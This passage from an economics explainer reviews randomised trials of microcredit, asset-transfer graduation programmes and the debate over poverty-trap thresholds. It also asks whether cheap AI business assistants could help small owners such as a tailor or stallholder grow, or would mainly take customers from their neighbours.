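If the tailor borrows $100 at 24% a year, the rate in the Hyderabad trial, she pays $2.24 a week, or $112 in all. The interest is only $12 because she owes less each week. Her δ + i is 4% a month, so she comes out slightly ahead if her stock earns 5% a month, as stock did in Sri Lanka.

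The weekly schedule is harder to meet. As with the earlier one-year loan, earnings of 5% a month cover only about half of each instalment. A purchase would have to earn about 9.7% a month to cover the instalments by itself. If it took ten weeks to earn anything, she would have paid back $22 of the $100 by then.

Interest rates differ widely between lenders. The table covers seven randomised trials and uses lender data from Meager (2019), *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*. The last column is the monthly interest rate plus 2% a month for wear.

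| Country | Interest a year | Loan as a share of average yearly income | Return needed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 12% | 118% | 3.0% |
| Morocco | 13.5% | 21% | 3.1% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 22% | 9% | 3.8% |
| India | 24% | 22% | 4.0% |
| Mongolia | 24% | 36% | 4.0% |
| Philippines | 63% | 24% | 7.3% |
| Mexico | 100% | 6% | 10.3% |

An owner earning 5% a month would gain by borrowing in the first five countries and lose in the other two. The small Mexican shops that earned 20% to 30% a month on their grants could have afforded even the Mexican interest rate.

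### Seven trials together

In five of these trials, lenders started offering loans in randomly chosen communities and stayed out of others. In Bosnia and the Philippines, lenders made loans to randomly chosen applicants on the borderline of qualifying. The trials lasted between 14 and 40 months.

Meager analysed the household data from all seven trials together. She assumed that microcredit has its own true effect in each country and that these effects scatter around a common average, and she estimated the average and the scatter at the same time. If the seven results differ by no more than chance would produce, they count as evidence about nearly the same effect. If they differ by more, they count as evidence about different effects, and the estimated average is less certain.

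Meager estimated that access to microcredit raised a household's business profit by an average of about $7 every two weeks, in 2010 dollars adjusted for local prices. Households without the new access made an average of $95 every two weeks. There is a 95% probability that the true average effect lies between a loss of $3 and a gain of about $25. Meager puts the chance that it is negative at about 15%, and the chance that it is $13 or more at no more than 15%. Business revenue and household spending also seem to have risen slightly, but zero is well within the range for both.

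Pooling the data as if they came from one big trial gives a clear rise in revenue, but the rise is no longer clear once the analysis allows for real differences between countries. Meager estimates that about 60% of the variation in the seven results was chance, but the rest still makes predictions uncertain. In a new but similar place, she estimates a one in four chance that microcredit would lower average profits and a one in four chance that it would raise them by more than $11 every two weeks.

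These figures measure the effect of having a lender nearby, and many households never borrowed. Low take-up does not seem to explain the small effects, though, because the effects were not reliably larger in the Bosnian and Philippine trials, where more than 80% of the people offered loans took them. Lower interest rates went with somewhat better results, which is consistent with the δ + i rule, but seven trials are far too few to establish a link.

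Bateman and Duvendack (2019), in *Misunderstanding the average impact of microcredit*, see Meager's paper as an attempt to excuse microcredit for helping the poor much less than its promoters had promised. They also object to her claim that critics have exaggerated the harm. Her averages support their view that microcredit fell short of its promises, but are weaker evidence about harm, since an average near zero can hide some families' losses.

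### Most households and the top quarter

Researchers can see how an average effect is distributed by comparing households by rank. For example, they could line up 100 households with access to microcredit and 100 without, each group from lowest to highest profit. The effect at the 50th percentile is the difference in profit between the two households ranked 50th, and the effect at the 90th is the difference between the two ranked 90th. If the difference were zero for the first 75 places and $60 a month for each of the last 25, the average gain would be $15 a month, but the lowest 75 profits would be the same as without the loans.

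Meager (2022), in *Aggregating distributional treatment effects*, found a pattern similar to that invented example. From the 5th to the 75th percentile of household profit, the estimated effect of microcredit is zero, with little uncertainty. Above that, the effects are large but very uncertain, particularly among households with business experience. She considers these estimates more reliable than averages, because a few very high earners can swing an average by themselves.

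Much of the flat stretch probably consists of households with no business, which Meager's earlier paper counted as making zero profit. In Hyderabad they were about 70% of the comparison group. The flat stretch is therefore better evidence of how rarely loans turned people into profitable owners than of what loans did for existing businesses. Widespread business failure looks unlikely because it would have lowered profits somewhere along that stretch, though debt can hurt a family without reducing its business profit. Comparing ranks also can't show which households gained, because a household at the 90th percentile with microcredit might have been at the 60th without it.

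The 2019 paper splits households by whether they already ran a business. Among those that did not, the effect on profit was almost exactly zero in every country. Existing owners gained more on average, but in some countries they gained almost nothing, and in others the estimate was large and negative. Melvyn Weeks used machine learning and also found signs that some households' profits rose and others' fell, even though there was no average effect. That result depended on the method, and the estimates became much less precise when he used a different algorithm.

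### Hyderabad after six years

Most of the seven trials ended within three years, which may be too soon to see growth that pays for itself. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues followed households in the Hyderabad trial for six years (*Can Microfinance Unlock a Poverty Trap for Some Entrepreneurs?*, 2019, revised 2024).

The researchers sorted 104 neighbourhoods into similar pairs and randomly chose one from each pair. A large lender called Spandana moved into the 52 chosen neighbourhoods between April 2006 and April 2007, and into the other 52 from May 2008. In October 2010 the state government unexpectedly barred microlenders from making new loans or approaching clients for repayment. Nearly every borrower defaulted, and microcredit disappeared from the city. Two years later the researchers surveyed 5,744 households, comparing neighbourhoods where microcredit had been available for about four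 years with neighbourhoods where it had been available for about two.

The difference in borrowing was small. By the time lending stopped, families that already had a business before Spandana arrived had borrowed an average of about 4,600 rupees from it in the early neighbourhoods and 2,400 in the late ones, according to the paper's 2019 version by Banerjee and colleagues. (At the time, 45 to 50 rupees were worth a dollar.) Yet in 2012 these existing owners, about 30% of all households, were clearly doing better in the early neighbourhoods:

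| In 2012 | Existing owners, late neighbourhoods | Difference for existing owners in early neighbourhoods | Difference for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business assets | about 12,900 rupees | +3,142 (24%) | +816, could be chance |
| Profit a month | about 4,500 rupees | +1,268 (28%) | +264, could be chance |
| Wages paid a month | about 700 rupees | +587, borderline | +275 |
| Households with a business | 60% | +6 points | +2 points, could be chance |
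| Business debt to other lenders | about 17,500 rupees | +12,052 (69%) | +1,453, could be chance |

The paper's abstract reports a 35% gain in assets and its introduction reports 40%, but its detailed results imply about 24%. In the 2019 version, the assets owners held rose by almost 25% and their spending on new assets rose by 40%, so the introduction's 40% probably comes from the spending figure.

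#### Did revenue really double?

Banerjee and colleagues also report that existing owners' revenue more than doubled. They calculated this using logarithms, after adding one rupee to everyone's revenue so that households with none could be included. On that scale, doubling revenue counts as an increase of 0.7, while going from nothing to 7,500 rupees, which is typical for the owners still trading, counts as an increase of 8.9.

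By 2012 about 40% of the existing owners in the late neighbourhoods no longer had a business, and early credit had kept an extra 6% going. By a rough calculation, those extra survivors account for about four fifths of the measured rise in revenue. Owners who would have stayed in business anyway probably sold about 25% more, in line with their gains in assets and profit, rather than twice as much.

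The researchers also say the benefits grew over time, but the profit figures alone do not clearly show this. In the 2019 version, existing owners gained about 2,200 rupees a month after two years, which doubled their profit. After four years the gain was no longer statistically clear, and after six it was 1,268 rupees. The researchers treated extreme values differently in different rounds, so these amounts are not strictly comparable, but they fit a lasting head start better than a widening gap.

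#### Sewing by hand or by machine

Banerjee and colleagues explain the results with two ways of running a business. VoxEU's *How microfinance can help entrepreneurs escape poverty trap* illustrates them with a woman who can sew by hand or, if she starts with enough money, buy a sewing machine. In the model, a business with K rupees of capital brings in

45·K^0.4 by the cheap method, or K − 7,900 by the better one.

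Returns on the cheap method fall from the first rupee, and it isn't worth investing more than about 650 rupees in it. The better method has a fixed cost of 7,900 rupees, after which each extra rupee earns the same return. Over a year, a business uses up 40% of its capital, mostly on materials and wages.

An owner using her own money therefore ends the year with (K − 7,900) + 0.6K. This beats keeping K in cash only if K is above about 13,200 rupees. Now suppose she can borrow 12,000 rupees at 25% a year. The interest costs her 3,000, so the business has to be bigger, at about 18,200. But 12,000 of that is the lender's money, so she needs only about 6,200 of her own instead of 13,200. (The paper gives 18,500 and 13,500, probably because it calculates in steps of a few hundred rupees.)

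In the model, a third of existing owners are too poor to reach the better method even with a loan, and 30% can reach it without one. The remaining 37%, about one in nine households in the whole sample, can reach it only with a loan. These owners account for 73% of the total rise in capital. The model predicts a gain in capital of 8,053 rupees after six years, close to the 7,342 rupees measured in the survey.

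Borrowing from other lenders is a test of the idea. An owner whose business is already growing fast should be borrowing all she can before a microlender arrives, so a new lender wouldn't lead her to borrow more from relatives or moneylenders. An owner who can't raise enough to buy a machine has no reason to borrow up to her limit, but once a microloan puts the machine within reach, it makes sense for her to borrow from other lenders too. Existing owners in the early neighbourhoods did take on much more business debt from other lenders, both two and six years after Spandana arrived.

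This evidence supports the idea of a threshold but weakens the case for self-financing. The extra business debt was 12,052 rupees, almost four times the extra assets, so borrowing paid for much of the growth. At 25% a year, interest on that debt would be about 250 rupees a month. That is a fifth of the extra profit, if owners had not already subtracted the interest.

The model's growth after the jump is also partly an assumption, because its better method has constant returns, as in the version of the tailor's shop that never stops growing. Banerjee and colleagues tried a version with falling returns and could not rule out constant ones, but that does not show that returns are constant. Their estimates come from a small sample of young businesses, and the 95% range for the fixed cost runs from 100 rupees, which would create hardly any threshold, to 14,400.

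#### Choosing the group afterwards

The researchers chose to focus on existing business owners after the first survey showed that they gained and others did not. If you split a trial's participants in enough ways, some group will appear to have gained just by chance. Resurveying the same families four years later doesn't fully solve this problem, because if the lottery happened to put more of the ambitious owners in the early neighbourhoods, the owners in those neighbourhoods would still be ahead in 2012.

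A machine-learning analysis of the Moroccan trial found that already having a business was the only household characteristic that consistently predicted a larger gain. Meager's work on the other trials found the same pattern on average, though she warns that India's result does not hold everywhere.

Banerjee and colleagues also used the order in which Spandana opened its branches to check whether existing owners gained just because their businesses were older. They looked at new businesses that opened shortly before the lender reached their neighbourhood, and others that opened in the same months in places it had already reached. On an index of business results, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than similar businesses in the paired neighbourhoods. The second group scored 0.18 lower, though that could be chance. The researchers estimate that microcredit led to 18% more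 businesses opening. If loans did nothing for these extra businesses, they must have been about two thirds of a standard deviation worse than the others to explain the result. A cheap AI tool could have a similar effect by drawing in people who would not otherwise have started a business.

Differences in starting wealth also explain part of the gap. In a subsample with pre-trial data, the researchers weighted the existing owners to be as poor as everyone else. The owners' extra gain then fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

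Another result fits poorly with the threshold explanation. When lending stopped in 2010, some borrowers had just received a loan they would never have to repay, while others had almost finished repaying an old one. This accident of timing left the first group about 8,000 rupees better off. The researchers found that this group's businesses were no better two years later, so debt forgiveness does not appear to explain the gains in the early neighbourhoods. But if many owners were stuck just below the price of a better way of working, an extra 8,000 rupees should have allowed some of them to adopt it. The estimates are imprecise and could hide a real gain, and the simultaneous loss of future credit may have discouraged owners from expanding.

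### Loans on other terms

Owners may also gain little from microcredit because the standard loan is badly designed for buying tools. *Saving microfinance through innovative lending*, a brief from the International Growth Centre, argues that loans do more good when lenders relax the usual rules.

The simplest change is to delay the first repayment. In the Kolkata trial, a wait of two months instead of two weeks raised household business profit by almost half. Erica Field, Rohini Pande and their co-authors reported in 2013 that women with the longer wait also invested more at the start, but that more of them defaulted. Suppose an extra five borrowers in every hundred stopped paying halfway through a one-year loan. The lender would lose about 2.5% of the money it lent. Because borrowers owe only about half of their loan on average over the year, the lender would have to raise its interest rate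 by about five percentage points to make up the loss. That adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the monthly return a purchase has to earn, which seems small compared with the gain in profit.

Delaying repayment helps most when a purchase takes time to raise profit. A loan for a phone with a free AI assistant would not need a delay, because most of any gain comes at the start. A $39 phone bought on the standard terms would cost 88 cents a week. An owner who gained 15% from the assistant, like the stronger Kenyan owners, could easily pay that, but one whose profit fell would have to pay it even though she was earning less. The main risk in such a loan is that the advice doesn't work, and better repayment terms don't reduce that risk.

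Payments on a one-year, $500 loan for a sewing machine at 2% monthly interest would be $47 a month, almost a third of the tailor's income. A two-year loan would lower them to $26 a month, about what the machine brings in.

Faisal Bari, Kashif Malik, Muhammad Meki and Simon Quinn offered experienced microcredit clients in Pakistan the chance to buy a business asset worth four times their previous borrowing limit. The clients bought it through hire purchase, paying in instalments and gradually taking over ownership. The comparison group could take an interest-free loan of the usual size. Clients with the larger offer ended up with bigger businesses and higher profits, and the gains lasted. Their households also spent more, including on food and schooling. Banerjee and colleagues cite this trial as further evidence that small businesses grow in jumps. Hire purchase also helps self-financing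 growth because the money goes straight into equipment. In Ghana, women's profits rose much more when a grant came as goods than when it came as cash.

The clients in Pakistan had already repaid earlier loans, so they were probably more reliable and more committed than the average stallholder. In Egypt, Gharad Bryan, Dean Karlan and Adam Osman studied larger loans to owners of small firms and found only a small average effect. They then used psychological tests and other information to predict who would gain most. Owners predicted to gain most earned much more with the larger loan, while those predicted to gain least earned less than they would have with a smaller one. The researchers suggest that some owners were too optimistic and took on too much risk. The results of strong and weak owners differed in a similar way in the Kenyan trial of AI advice.

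So larger loans need better ways of choosing who gets them. Psychological tests are one option. The neighbours in Amravati could pick out owners with high returns, though less accurately when money depended on their answers. In West Bengal, lenders paid local agents based on how the loans turned out, and the agents found productive borrowers who were less likely to default. In Mali, farmers who chose to borrow tended to have more to gain than those who didn't.

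Standard microcredit lenders often advertise that they don't select their clients, and in Hyderabad the members of a group all got loans of about the same size. An owner who could have used three times as much had to get the rest elsewhere, which may be why existing business owners there borrowed heavily from relatives, suppliers and moneylenders.

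## Asset transfers and the threshold out of poverty

Banerjee and colleagues explained the Hyderabad results by supposing that some owners are stuck because they can't quite afford a better way of working. If they are right, small extra profits may never lead to growth, while one large gift could raise an owner's income permanently. Economists have tested the idea by giving very poor households a large asset, usually a cow, and following them for up to eleven years.

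### Two resting points and a threshold

In the growth formula, the tailor's capital settles at $900, where the 12% of her income that she puts back just covers wear of 2% a month. Now suppose she could also open a proper workshop. The deposit, the wiring and an industrial machine would tie up $1,500 that earns nothing by itself, but the rest of her capital would bring in three times as much as the same sum does in her stall. She uses whichever method earns more, so her monthly income is

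y = max[A·k^0.3, 3·A·(k − 1,500)^0.3]

Arunachalam and Shenoy (2017), in *Poverty Traps, Convergence, and the Dynamics of Household Income*, use a fixed cost of this kind as the simplest model of a poverty trap. With the tailor's figures it works like this:

| Tailor's capital | Income a month | Put back (12%) | Lost to wear (2%) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | $150 | $18 | $18 | Stays the same |
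| $1,200 | $164 | $20 | $24 | Shrinks towards $900 |
| $1,600 | $233 | $28 | $32 | Shrinks towards $900 |
| $1,800 | $324 | $39 | $36 | Grows towards $3,350 |
| $3,350 | $559 | $67 | $67 | Stays the same |

Economists draw this as a curve, with a household's assets today along the bottom and its assets at a later date up the side. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. Assets grow where the curve lies above the diagonal and shrink where it lies below. The tailor's curve crosses the diagonal three times. At $900 and $3,350 it crosses from above, so a small gain or loss soon reverses. The middle crossing, at about $1,690, is the threshold. The curve crosses from below there, so a small gain or loss grows over time.

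If a relative gave her $700, she would have $1,600 and open the workshop, but her capital would slowly fall back to $900. If the gift were $900, her capital would grow to $3,350 and her income would nearly quadruple. The extra $200 would permanently raise her income by about $400 a month.

Without the workshop, the tailor's curve crosses the diagonal only once, at $900, so a loop between earnings and investment is not enough to create a trap. Bandiera and colleagues reserve the word "trap" for cases with at least two stable levels, because the remedies differ. One large transfer can end a trap, but somebody with a single low stable level needs regular support, or something that raises that level. A second stable level appears only if something bends the curve sharply. This could be a lumpy investment like the workshop, a household that can save only after it has paid for food, or a worker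 too hungry to earn enough for proper meals.

The tailor's trap also depends on her never saving more. If she put back 20% of her income instead of 12%, she would take home $120 a month at first instead of $132, and could open the workshop after about seven years. Arunachalam and Shenoy note that a household that can choose how much to save would invest more after any stroke of luck until it escaped the trap, so traps should matter less than the simple model implies. But cutting consumption to save can do lasting harm. Bandiera and colleagues review the case of a severe drought in Zimbabwe, when households protected their livestock at the expense of their health, and some young children never made up the growth they lost.

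### Graduation programmes

A graduation programme tries to get a very poor household past such a threshold in one go. BRAC designed the original in Bangladesh, and Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, describe what it provided. Women chose from several bundles of productive assets, each worth about 9,045 taka, and 91% chose a cow. BRAC encouraged them to keep it for at least two years. It also gave them income support for the first 40 weeks, and training, home visits and health support for up to two years. The asset was worth $490 after adjusting for low local prices, or about $130 at the exchange rate of the time, and the visits and training cost extra. (The other dollar figures from Bangladesh below are adjusted in the same way.)

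Researchers have since tested versions of the package by lottery in many countries. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2015 on trials in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, and Oriana Bandiera and colleagues reported on BRAC's own programme in 2017. Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, call the long-run effects "remarkably positive and persistent", though Karlan and Udry worked on the six-country study. The three also reanalysed the data from BRAC's programme and confirmed large average gains in assets, income and consumption. Banerjee, Duflo and Garima Sharma still found gains in West Bengal ten years after the transfer, but in Ethiopia the gains were fading by the time of a later follow-up.

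Gains from an asset transfer can last without growing. Karlan, Raswan and Udry compared what recipients owned just after the transfer with what they owned three or four years later. In Peru and in two Bangladeshi programmes, average assets had grown regardless of how much recipients started with, while in Ghana and India they had shrunk. In Ethiopia and Pakistan, recipients who started with little tended to gain and those who started with more tended to lose. In Honduras, assets barely changed. The Indian households were the ones in West Bengal that lived better for a decade, so a family can use up part of a gift and still benefit for years. But if assets had compounded, as self-financing growth requires, they would have grown in every country.

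The asset may not be the most important part of the package. In Ghana, households that received goats without the rest of the programme had no long-run gain. In Niger, Thomas Bossuroy and colleagues (2022) found that a version with strong psychological and social support, but no lump sum of cash, did about as well as the full package. Mahreen Mahmud and Emma Riley reported strong results in 2025 from a programme that worked with whole villages on saving and behaviour and transferred very little. If thresholds were the main reason for the programmes' success, leaving out the large transfer should have removed most of the gains. Support may instead have raised what households earned from the assets they had, or the share they saved.

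### A threshold at the price of a cow

The best-known estimate of a threshold comes from a study of BRAC's programme that followed 6,732 very poor women in 1,309 villages. BRAC gave about half of them assets in 2007 and offered the programme to the others several years later. Researchers surveyed the women five times by 2018.

Most of these women worked as farm labourers or maids for about 5.6 taka an hour. Women in the richest households earned almost four times as much, mainly by raising livestock. Households in these villages typically owned around $15 or around $35,000 of productive assets, with few in between. By giving out cows, BRAC moved more than 3,000 households into this gap, where a poverty threshold would be if one existed.

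Balboni and colleagues plotted the assets of 3,292 recipients four years after the transfer against their assets just after it. The curve was S-shaped and crossed the diagonal from below at 9,309 taka ($504), slightly more than the value of a typical cow ($488). Recipients who started below that threshold lost about 14% of their assets over the four years, and those who started above it gained about 16%. By 2018 the asset gap between the two groups had widened by about $580, and households above the threshold had gained $190 in annual spending relative to the others.

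The households that pulled ahead spent less at first. Two years after the transfer, their spending had fallen by about $125 a year relative to the rest, and it did not catch up until the seventh year. Self-financing growth requires this pattern, in which a household takes less out of the business early on and lives better later.

Balboni and colleagues think the households below the threshold lacked the things that make a cow profitable. A cart, for example, lets a family sell milk at a distant market for a better price, but a family without one cannot rent one for a day. The median shortfall was only about 300 taka ($16), roughly the price of a cart or a shed. The threshold also seemed to be lower for women with some schooling, for those who saved more, and in villages where cows earned more, and higher for women whose anxiety interfered with their daily work.

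Balboni and colleagues used a model of how the women divided their time to estimate that 90% of them would do best by specialising in livestock if they had as much capital as their richer neighbours. Only 1% were doing so. For the two thirds of women the model could cover, reaching that level of capital would be worth $16 million a year, while transfers large enough to take them to the threshold would cost about $1 million. The $1 million excludes training and home visits, and the transfers would produce the $16 million gain only if crossing the threshold led women to that higher level of capital.

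### The dispute over the Bangladeshi threshold

Karlan, Raswan and Udry looked for a similar threshold in the seven other graduation trials and found none. They then reanalyzed the Bangladeshi data and argued that the threshold there depends on two choices in the analysis.

The first choice is how to average households whose fortunes differ widely. Suppose two households each start with 10,000 taka, and four years later one has nothing and the other has 30,000. Their average has risen to 15,000. Balboni and colleagues instead averaged the logarithm of assets. They first added 1,000 taka to each household's assets, because 8.4% of recipients reported none after four years and zero has no logarithm. On that scale, the same two households average about 4,600 taka, so they seem to have become poorer. When Karlan, Raswan and Udry used plain taka, or added 10,000 before taking the logarithm, recipients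 at every starting level of assets gained on average. When they added only 1 taka, recipients at every level lost on average. They found no threshold in any of these versions, or in the one they consider most realistic, which adds 100 taka for a few hand tools that the survey probably missed.

The second choice is how to value the cow. Balboni and colleagues counted a household's starting assets as whatever it owned plus the usual price of a cow in its area. That price ranged from 7,500 to 12,000 taka and was above the threshold in 12 of the 20 areas. Two women who owned nothing could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold if they lived in different areas. Among the 1,549 recipients who reported no assets beforehand, about half fell on each side.

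Most of the areas with cheap cows were also in a poor northern region where rivers erode the land, and assets grew more slowly there even among poor households that had received no transfer. Once Karlan, Raswan and Udry allowed for local cow prices, households above the threshold no longer had a statistically clear lead in assets, spending or earnings after eleven years. Much of the original lead in land also came from three households that went from owning no land to owning land worth between 2 and 5 million taka.

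In *Why do people stay poor?*, a reply with the same title as the original paper, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) accept that an S-shaped curve proves little when households differ. If less productive people also start with less, the average curve can look like a trap even though nobody is in one. If enough households are very productive, their growth can hide a trap that holds others back. Balboni and colleagues add that averages in taka describe the mean household, while averages in logarithms come closer to the typical one. When they assumed that everyone owned at least the cheapest asset reported by a poor household nearby, the threshold reappeared.

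They rely more on the comparison between villages with and without the programme, and on a test that Arunachalam and Shenoy devised. If all households tend toward the same level of assets, richer households should always be more likely to lose assets next, because more of them have had temporary good luck. If there is a threshold, the chance of losing assets should drop suddenly just above it. This happened in Bangladesh, where about 55% of recipients just below the threshold had more assets four years later, compared with about 75% just above it.

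The reply reports that the same test points to a threshold in both the cheap-cow and expensive-cow areas. Karlan, Raswan and Udry found this when they sorted households into ten equal-sized groups, but not when they used bands of equal width. The Bangladeshi data therefore support the reply's claim, which is only that some households were trapped. According to the reply, the researchers cannot tell which ones. The data are much weaker evidence for a particular figure such as $504, which is not a suitable savings target for an owner elsewhere.

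### How many people are trapped

Jee's *Escaping the Poverty Trap* combines data from 27 randomised trials of cash and asset transfers, covering about 75,000 households in 17 countries. Jee estimated how much households produced with different amounts of assets and how much they consumed, then used these estimates to work out where their assets would settle. In 60% of the studies, the average household's assets could settle at more than one level.

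According to Bandiera and colleagues, Jee found that 59% of households were below the threshold in their area, but only 25% of all households were trapped. The other 34% included people productive enough to save their way past the threshold and people who would slide back after a transfer of any size. Jee's estimate of the trapped share ranged from 10% to 26% under different assumptions. Households just above the threshold were 42% more likely to own a cow than those just below it, while owning chickens made little difference, so large purchases seem to matter. In Kenya, Jee's threshold of $974 was fairly close to the $774 price of a metal roof.

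Jee's results depend on the assumption that a more able household produces proportionally more at every level of assets. He thinks this assumption fits rural areas better than cities, where people can choose among many kinds of work. Owners such as the tailor and the stallholder mostly work in cities, so his estimate is better evidence about farm households than about the owners who would use an AI adviser.

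Arunachalam and Shenoy found no poverty trap in rural India. They applied their test to households surveyed in 1969, 1982 and 1999, a period that began with a stagnant economy and ended with a fast-growing one. The chance of losing ground did not clearly drop at any level of income, as it would at the threshold of a trap. More than 60% of the households in the poorest quarter in 1969 had moved into a higher quarter by 1982. But upper castes were heading for almost three times the wealth of the most disadvantaged castes. A one-off transfer would not close that gap, because the gap comes from how society treats people and not from how much they start with.

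They also warn that a household may grow so slowly at first that it seems stuck for several years, then speed up once it can afford a better method. They call this a "poverty morass", and researchers could easily mistake it for a trap in a three-year trial.

Kraay and McKenzie's 2014 review found no conclusive evidence for the assumptions behind many theories of poverty traps. They argue that a trap requires a lack of worthwhile steps between the poor method and the good one. A woman who can't afford a cow at 9,000 taka might buy a chicken for 100, sell eggs, and then buy a goat for 1,000. If each purchase is profitable, she can work her way up to the cow. In the grant trials with tiny firms, the first $100 of stock earned high returns in Sri Lanka and even higher ones in Mexico, which supports their argument.

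The clearest poverty traps appear where people have few ways to invest in small steps. Lybbert and colleagues followed 55 herding households in southern Ethiopia for 17 years and found a threshold of 15 to 20 cattle, the smallest herd that lets a household move to better pasture each season. A smaller herd did not give households part of that advantage, and they had nothing else to invest in. A stallholder in a city can add a little stock, rent a machine by the hour or sell something new, so she is less likely to face a single large threshold.

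### Why some people gamble on a big prize

A threshold out of poverty changes the value of a small gain. Joseph Kaboski and colleagues tested this in Uganda by offering people a choice between a safer lottery with a smaller prize and a riskier one with a larger prize. According to Bandiera and colleagues' summary of the study, 27% chose the riskier lottery although it paid less on average. Winners of the larger prize made large, indivisible investments that winners of the smaller prize could not afford.

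Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of $120, worth $60 on average, and another gives a one-in-ten chance of $500, worth $50. Somebody who can use any extra dollar productively should prefer the first. Somebody who needs a $500 machine, and can't save or borrow for it, may sensibly choose the second. More than a quarter of people chose the riskier lottery, which suggests that many wanted a lump sum they had no better way to get, though some may simply have enjoyed the risk. Rotating savings groups may appeal to people partly because they provide a similar lump sum without the gamble.

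An AI tool that adds a few dollars a month provides a small, fairly steady gain, unlike a one-time asset transfer. The owner can still use the gains to buy something large that can't be bought in parts, if they can save the money for long enough.

### What a cheap AI tool can change

The price of a $39 phone with a free assistant is unlikely to be what keeps owners poor for years, because most could save for it within months or get it through a savings group. To lift them out of poverty, the assistant would have to earn enough to pay for whatever they lack that is keeping them poor.

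For the poorest households, self-financing growth is a long way off. The average woman in BRAC's programme worked about 990 hours a year for 5.6 taka an hour, or roughly 5,600 taka a year. If an AI tool raised her earnings by 10% and she saved every extra taka, it would take her about 16 years to get from the typical 280 taka of assets to the estimated threshold. Even that is optimistic, because she was a labourer with no business of her own, and the tool could offer little useful advice on work such as weeding someone else's field.

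An owner like the tailor could gain more, because good advice raises A, which moves both her resting point and her threshold. The Kenyan trial gives a range to work with, from a gain of about 15% for strong owners to a loss of nearly 10% for weak ones. If advice changed A by those amounts, and she still put back 12% of her income, her position would change as follows:

| Change in A | Where her capital settles | Threshold | Distance between them |
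|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $1,690 | $790 |
| 15% gain | $1,100 | $1,600 | $500 |
| 10% loss | $775 | $1,890 | $1,115 |

Good advice would take her more than a third of the way, but her capital would stop growing at $1,100. To pass the threshold without saving a larger share, she would need a tool that raised A by about 46%, three times the gain of the strong Kenyan owners. Bad advice would do the most damage to an owner who had only just passed the threshold. With $1,800 of capital, she would keep growing without an adviser, but a 10% loss from bad advice would start her sliding back towards $775.

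A tool could also lower the cost of the better method. If the assistant raised A by 15% and the workshop's fixed cost fell from $1,500 to about $1,070, the lower resting point would disappear and the tailor could grow to the higher one by reinvesting her usual share. An AI assistant might reduce the fixed cost by finding customers online, so that she could use smaller premises, or by handling bookings for a shared machine. Ugandan carpenters already rent planers, without any AI, instead of paying $4,000 to buy one. Where renting works that well, the threshold may already be gone.

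The tailor might also escape through steady improvement in free AI tools. If better models raised her A by 3% a year, it would take about thirteen years to rise by the 46% that removes her trap. Her capital would take longer, about eighteen years, to reach the roughly $1,540 at which the workshop starts to pay. Arunachalam and Shenoy argue more generally that technological progress makes a household trap almost irrelevant, because it eventually lifts everyone past a fixed barrier. They add that the trap would survive if the fixed cost rose in step with productivity. That could happen to the tailor if customers came to expect work that only newer, more expensive machines can do.

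A small gain could matter much sooner for a household that has just received a transfer. If the Bangladeshi estimates are right, many recipients were only about 300 taka short of the threshold after they got the cow. The same 10% rise in earnings, which would have taken 16 years to pay for the cow, would cover that gap in a little over six months. AI advice might therefore help more alongside a graduation programme than in place of one, for example by helping a woman find a better price for milk or notice early that the cow is ill.

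An AI assistant might also take over some of the coaching, which the trials in Ghana and Niger suggest is important. It would be much cheaper than a human coach, but the coaches in these programmes visited people at home, often people who could not read, and helped them with discouragement as well as business. GiveDirectly's planned trial will not show whether a chatbot can replace them, because it compares the chatbot with no adviser rather than with a human coach.

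## Customers, competitors and the local economy

To reach the higher resting point, the tailor would have to sell several times as many clothes as she does now. The growth formula leaves out demand, so in it she can do that whenever she has the capital. In practice, her new customers may be people who already buy from the tailor next door. Economists call it business stealing when one firm's extra sales come from its neighbours' customers, even if nobody cheats. Cheap tools make this a particular risk because the neighbours can afford them too.

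### Ten stalls on one street

In a hypothetical street market, ten stalls sell the same snack for $1 a plate. Each plate costs 50 cents to make, and buyers want 3,000 plates a month in total, so each stall sells 300 and earns a profit of $150. One owner gets an AI assistant that writes better advertisements, and each buyer becomes 17% more likely to choose her stall than any one of the others. She now sells 345 plates, a 15% gain like that of the strong owners in the Kenyan AI trial. After paying $7.50 a month for the phone, data and her time, she earns $165. The other nine stalls each sell five fewer plates.

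| Stalls with the assistant | Monthly profit with it | Monthly profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $150 |
| One | $165 | $147.50 |
| Nine | about $145 | about $130 |
| All ten | $142.50 | – |

Once all ten stalls have the assistant, none has an advantage over the others. Each sells 300 plates again and pays $7.50 for the tool, so together the owners are $75 a month poorer than before. An owner who gave up the tool alone would do even worse, because her profit would fall to $130. All ten could therefore truthfully tell a researcher that the tool paid for itself.

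Advertising is close to the worst case. Suppose the assistant cuts waste instead, so that a plate costs 45 cents to make. The first owner to use it earns an extra $15 a month before paying for the tool. Once all ten have it, competition may push the price down to 95 cents. Each owner then earns 50 cents a plate, as before, but pays $7.50 a month for the tool. Buyers save $150 a month, twice the owners' combined loss, so the neighbourhood is better off, but the owners have no extra money for a second tool. They would gain only if the 5% price cut raised sales by more than 5%.

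### How a trial can count the neighbours

An ordinary randomised trial can make business stealing look like growth. If a lottery gave the advertising assistant to five of the ten stalls, the winners would sell about 323 plates each and the losers about 277. The trial would show a 17% rise in sales, but the street's total would be unchanged because the winners' gains would equal the losers' losses.

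Researchers can avoid this by drawing lots twice, first to pick markets and then to pick owners within them. That gives them three groups: owners with the tool, their neighbours without it, and owners in markets where nobody has it. Comparing the neighbours with owners in the markets without the tool shows what the neighbours gained or lost, and comparing whole markets shows whether total sales rose. Such a trial needs dozens of markets, not just hundreds of owners.

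The Kenyan AI trial had only one round of random assignment. It recruited owners through Facebook, so they were probably not competing with one another, but it did not survey neighboring shops.

### Training in Kenyan markets

*Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie and Puerto, 2021) tested a five-day course from the International Labour Organization in a study of 3,537 women in 157 rural markets. Most of them sold fruit, vegetables, grain or dried fish, or ran food kiosks and hair salons. The women made about $13 a week. One lottery chose 93 of the markets, and a second chose 1,172 of the 2,160 women in those markets to be invited to the course.

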